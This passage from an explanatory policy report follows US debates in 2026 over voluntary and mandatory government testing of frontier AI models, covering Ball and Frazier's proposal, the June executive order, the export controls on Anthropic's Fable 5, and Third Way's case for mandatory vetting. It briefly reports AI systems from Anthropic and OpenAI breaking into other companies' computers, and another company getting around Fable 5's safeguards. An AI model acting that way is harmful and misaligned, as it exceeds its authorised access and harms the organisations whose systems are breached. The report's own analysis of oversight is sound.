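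### Disclosure without an obligation

Hammond acknowledged that the leading companies had been good about reporting incidents and sharing information voluntarily. But he wrote that omitting or delaying relevant information "shouldn't even be an option".

Testing remained voluntary under the AI Action Plan. CAISI was to test frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, and Transformer noted that companies still had no obligation to evaluate their models at all. Even a developer that agreed to a CAISI test could choose not to share what it had learned from its own tests.

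Hammond described the plan as strengthening oversight of frontier companies, and cited the new information-sharing centre as a way for them to report incidents promptly to the government. This went further than the White House's proposal, which gave the centre's purpose as sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. AI developers might take part, but the plan did not require them to report anything.

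He did not say in July how the government should close the gap, although in March he had suggested using the Defense Production Act or reviving the reporting rule. That rule stemmed from Biden's executive order, and he was now comparing the plan favourably to that order. His position is still coherent if he objected to most of the order but wanted to keep one part of it. A narrow duty to report is much less extensive than the EU's AI Act, but it is still a legal duty, and the administration he was praising had declined to impose one.

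The administration was willing to ask for disclosure about political bias. By Hammond's account, developers selling to the government could largely satisfy the executive order on that subject by revealing their system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) and how they had fine-tuned their models. No comparable condition required them to disclose what they knew about a model's usefulness for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Ball's essay on leaving government suggests one reason. He wrote that the plan rested on the idea that the private sector would lead in developing AI, "including many crucial aspects of its governance".

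### The 18-month forecast

Hammond saw the matter as urgent because he thought it plausible that "extremely powerful, autonomous AI systems" would emerge within 18 months, with immediate risks in cyber- and biosecurity. That period ends in late January 2027. By early December 2026, his forecast had held up well for software and hacking, where AI agents could do long and difficult tasks largely on their own. Biology is harder to judge, because a model can make an attack easier without anyone attempting one.

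Because he said only that this was "plausible", an uneventful 18 months would not have proved him wrong. In March he had made a stronger claim, that AI seemed likely to surpass people across most cognitive domains "within the next year or two". People still disagreed about that claim in December 2026. Both forecasts left much less time than the median date of 2032 for AGI that he had cited in 2023. A shorter timeline weakened the case for waiting to see whether companies would keep sharing information voluntarily.

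## The 2026 proposal for voluntary testing before release

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. UK AISI tested Mythos and found that it could, with some reliability, run a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Ball and Frazier (2026) cite this finding in *Kicking the Tires* in response to people who dismissed the restrictions as publicity. OpenAI soon had a model with abilities similar to those of Mythos.

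Until then the Trump administration had accepted whatever access developers volunteered. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House cyber director's office had met technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos. The office was also considering whether the Pentagon should have to test models that federal, state and local governments use. According to Fortune (2026), another idea was an executive order creating a working group with industry on how to evaluate models before release.

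Officials were worried partly because a developer learns what its model can do weeks or months before anyone else can prepare. Small businesses, charities and local governments often have weak defences already.

### Why the president could not order it

Ball wrote *Kicking the Tires* with Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. It appeared on 5 May, while the White House was still weighing its options. They doubted that the president could force developers to submit models for vetting, and looked at three laws he might try to use.

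They spent most of their effort on the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used in 2023. Three of its parts, or titles, are relevant:

- Title I lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and put them ahead of other work.
- Title III lets him encourage production of critical materials and goods, for example with grants and loan guarantees.
- Title VII is a mixture of supporting powers. The government can use it to gather information from companies and to approve voluntary arrangements between them that competition law might otherwise forbid.

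Vetting a model is neither a purchase nor a subsidy, so Titles I and III are a poor fit. Title VII looks like a better fit because the Commerce Department can use it to assess the country's industrial base. But Ball and Frazier say that officials normally do this by taking testimony or inspecting a company's books, records and property to find weak points in supply chains. They think Congress meant Title VII to help administer the rest of the law, and that making a company hand over an AI model would stretch it too far.

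They say much less about the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents mostly use for sanctions, and the Communications Act of 1934, which covers broadcasting and telecommunications. They say only that using either law to review American companies' models would require a strained reading that courts would probably reject.

Ball and Frazier object to any use of Title VII to govern frontier models, so Ball disagrees with Hammond. Their objection is weaker against the compulsory reports Hammond wanted, because officials may already inspect "books, records and properties", and a report on a company's work is more like these than a model is.

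A month later, Just Security similarly concluded that the administration could mandate permits for new models only if an existing law plausibly allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

### The voluntary alternative

Ball and Frazier thought the government could get most of what it wanted without compulsion. Their plan has five steps:

1. A developer gives CAISI a model with materially new abilities two or three weeks before general release.
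2. CAISI tests it, using objective evaluations that are already public.
3. If CAISI concludes that the model would expose infrastructure, governments or private organisations to cyberattack, it immediately tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.
4. CISA's director decides whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the test in the Homeland Security Act.
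5. If the answer is yes, the director can use the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public and private bodies find and fix vulnerabilities, analyse malware and search their networks for intruders.

A significant incident is one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public confidence or public health and safety, among other things. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably qualify. They argue that even a couple of dozen criminals with a model like Mythos could do widespread economic damage.

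Suppose a developer plans to release such a model on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, and gives it to CAISI on 29 September. CAISI tests it for nine days, finds that it can break into the kind of network many counties use, and warns CISA on 8 October. The director takes two days to decide that a significant incident is imminent. The fund then pays for specialists to check election offices' systems from 10 October, ten days before anyone can buy access to the model. Some counties will fix their worst flaws in that time, but any that need a month to replace old software won't finish before the release.

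If the director decides that no incident is imminent, CISA has the warning but cannot use the fund. Either way, the developer can release the model on 20 October. The plan does not let CAISI or CISA stop the release, because its aim is to give defenders a head start.

### Consent, imminence and public tests

Ball and Frazier say the biggest "if" in the plan is whether developers will consent. They expect companies to agree because none would want to be blamed for having skipped federal testing if a wave of cyberattacks followed. They also argue that a voluntary system is the best way to keep a mandatory one "off the table".

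Their legal analysis weakens that last argument, because companies have less reason to volunteer to avoid mandatory vetting if the president can't lawfully impose it. The threat would have to come from Congress, or from a president willing to act first and defend himself in court later. Even a company with a long record of cooperation can refuse, as Anthropic did with UK AISI that September.

Still, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that endorsed the plan that week, worried that compulsion would let officials block releases until companies made political concessions. Officials might, for example, ask a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

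The "imminent" standard is a harder problem. CAISI can find out what a model can do, but not who will misuse it, against whom or when. The law requires a *specific* incident, and a model's release date does not show that an attack is imminent. CISA's director could interpret the standard as broadly as Ball and Frazier do, but then nearly every later frontier model would also qualify, and an emergency fund would become a permanent programme. Ball and Frazier warn against stretching the Defense Production Act, but their own proposal stretches the Homeland Security Act a little. The legal risk is probably smaller, since few people would sue to stop free help with their security.

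Ball and Frazier's proposal relies on public evaluations, which let developers see in advance what CAISI will measure and object if it changes the rules. But models can learn public test questions during training, which makes a high score less informative, and detailed hacking tests may give attackers ideas. CAISI could avoid some of these problems by publishing its methods and pass marks while keeping the tasks private. Ball and Frazier don't discuss this trade-off.

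The plan also does little about biological risks. CAISI could test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but the fund pays for cybersecurity. Although testing under the plan is voluntary, Ball supported mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. He, FAI president Zach Graves and senior fellow Josh Wentzel led an open letter calling for it that spring. The heads of major AI companies signed the letter, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026).

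### The June executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on testing on 2 June. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes it as a retreat after "a brief flirtation" with licensing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), kept testing voluntary, as Ball and Frazier had wanted, but gave the main role to a different agency.

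| | Ball and Frazier's plan | Trump's order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main agency | CAISI | The National Security Agency (NSA), whose director decides which models are covered |
| Tests | Publicly disclosed | Classified |
| Access | Two or three weeks before general release | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" |
| Subject | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| Help for defenders | CISA's response fund, if an incident is imminent | Security tools and services, and a clearinghouse for software flaws led by the Treasury |
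| Duty to take part | None | None |

Trump did not mention CAISI. He named its parent agency, NIST, only as one of several bodies to consult. He also wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing or approval before release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, and noted that the order relied on existing money. It was therefore unclear how agencies would pay for the clearinghouse or for the help promised to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

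The Foundation for American Innovation counted the order as a success. Its quarterly update said the order "reflects the case Dean has made" for voluntary testing instead of an "FDA for AI", a licensing agency modelled on the US drug regulator. That is fair in that the order does not make testing compulsory. But Dean Ball had wanted CAISI to do the testing with public evaluations, and Trump chose the NSA and classified tests instead.

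### The export controls

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could take a model off the market without a licensing law. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control bureau told the company to block foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Hoefer (2026) explained in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality. Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the models stayed offline for 18 days.

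Ball and Frazier had not considered export controls. In their defence, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says in effect that nobody in the industry could reasonably have expected the government to use them this way. Ball and Frazier's narrower legal claim may still be right, because an export control does not force a company to submit a model for testing. But a company that could lose its product overnight has a strong reason to seek the government's approval first, which leaves little difference between voluntary and mandatory testing.

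Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and been assured that it was safe. CAISI also seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the test results had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. This is a serious problem for the plan in *Kicking the Tires*, which assumes that officials will act on what CAISI finds.

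On 26 June FAI republished *What Should Be Done* (2026), a first-person post that appears to come from Ball's newsletter. *What Should Be Done* argues that the June order had really created an involuntary licensing system, and the post's author claims to have said so when Trump signed it. It cites as evidence the withdrawal of Fable and OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. According to the post, "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration.

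If Ball wrote it, he did so eight days after FAI announced his move to OpenAI and ten days before he started there, so he was commenting on restrictions on his future employer's product. The argument doesn't depend on that interest, since Cato also called the result "a licensing system in disguise". But the argument is hard to reconcile with FAI's quarterly update, which praised the same order for not imposing licensing.

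### CAISI's director, budget and reports

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. Chris Fall took over as director.

In May CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. FAI said the agreements extended voluntary testing to all five leading American developers, as Ball had urged. The Commerce Department later deleted without explanation the section of its website describing the agreements.

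Money was another constraint. FedScoop reported that Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same amount as in each of the two previous years. Half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. UK AISI had almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI.

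Drayson writes in *Updates from the AI Team* that FAI research fellow Daniel King had advocated more funding for CAISI, and that the $100 million in a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, was in line with his recommendations. Representative Obernolte, one of the bill's drafters, also tried to get $100 million into a separate bill that would give CAISI a basis in law. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, fully supported raising the amount. But a House rule limited it to $20 million, according to Transformer.

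In June the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. There may be good reasons to withhold a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network, but a complete halt is harder to justify, because AISI published general results in 2024 without giving attackers instructions.

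Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. In his letter of 30 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he argued that CAISI's research helps American developers of models and tests. FAI did not mention the halt in its quarterly list of policy developments, although it covered CAISI's new agreements and proposed funding.

### The unpublished August framework

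The administration finished its voluntary framework at the start of August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that this came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. Officials would not say what the tests measured or how they would report the results.

Only participating companies would see the framework's details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Forlini's article (2026) quotes one reaction in its headline, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still secret. Protect Democracy sued for records and received 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found very little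 in them.

Secret evaluations give developers much less protection than public ones would have. Companies in the process may know the tests, but customers, researchers and new competitors cannot tell whether officials apply them consistently. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The progressive group agreed with Cato and the June post on FAI's site about what the administration had built, though the three have very different politics.

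### Third Way's case for mandatory vetting

Third Way, a centre-left think tank, reached the opposite conclusion to Ball and Frazier. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argued on 20 August that Congress should require vetting and that models that fail should stay off the market. He compared frontier AI with cars, medicines and nuclear energy, and objected that developers can leave a voluntary system at any time.

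Sexton bases much of his case on the treatment of Fable 5. By his account, another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in earlier evaluations. The government then acted without finding that Fable was more dangerous than other models. Sexton says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, and asks whether the administration would have responded to it in the same way or was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. He thinks the government would treat companies more equally under a law with known procedures.

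Sexton suggests two ways to run the system. CAISI could decide which models are safe to release, with a budget of at least $100 million a year. Or the government could license private auditors, which AI companies would pay to check their models. He admits that CAISI might be slow and that a president could abuse its power, while auditors might be lenient with the companies paying them.

Sexton denies wanting to give the government a standing veto, saying it already has one. But a rule that keeps models that fail testing off the market is a veto, even if it is more predictable than a sudden export order. His stronger point against Ball and Frazier is that the government can block releases with or without a testing law, so without one, developers get neither freedom nor clear rules. However, his plan has to get through Congress, while theirs needed no new law.

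The two sides are closer on private auditors. Sexton argues that auditors could balance oversight with commercial incentives, citing an article Ball wrote for *The Economist* in April. FAI said that the Great American AI Act, which would have CAISI license such auditors, was structured like one of Ball's earlier proposals. In July Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Under it, auditors would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that neither bill requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public.
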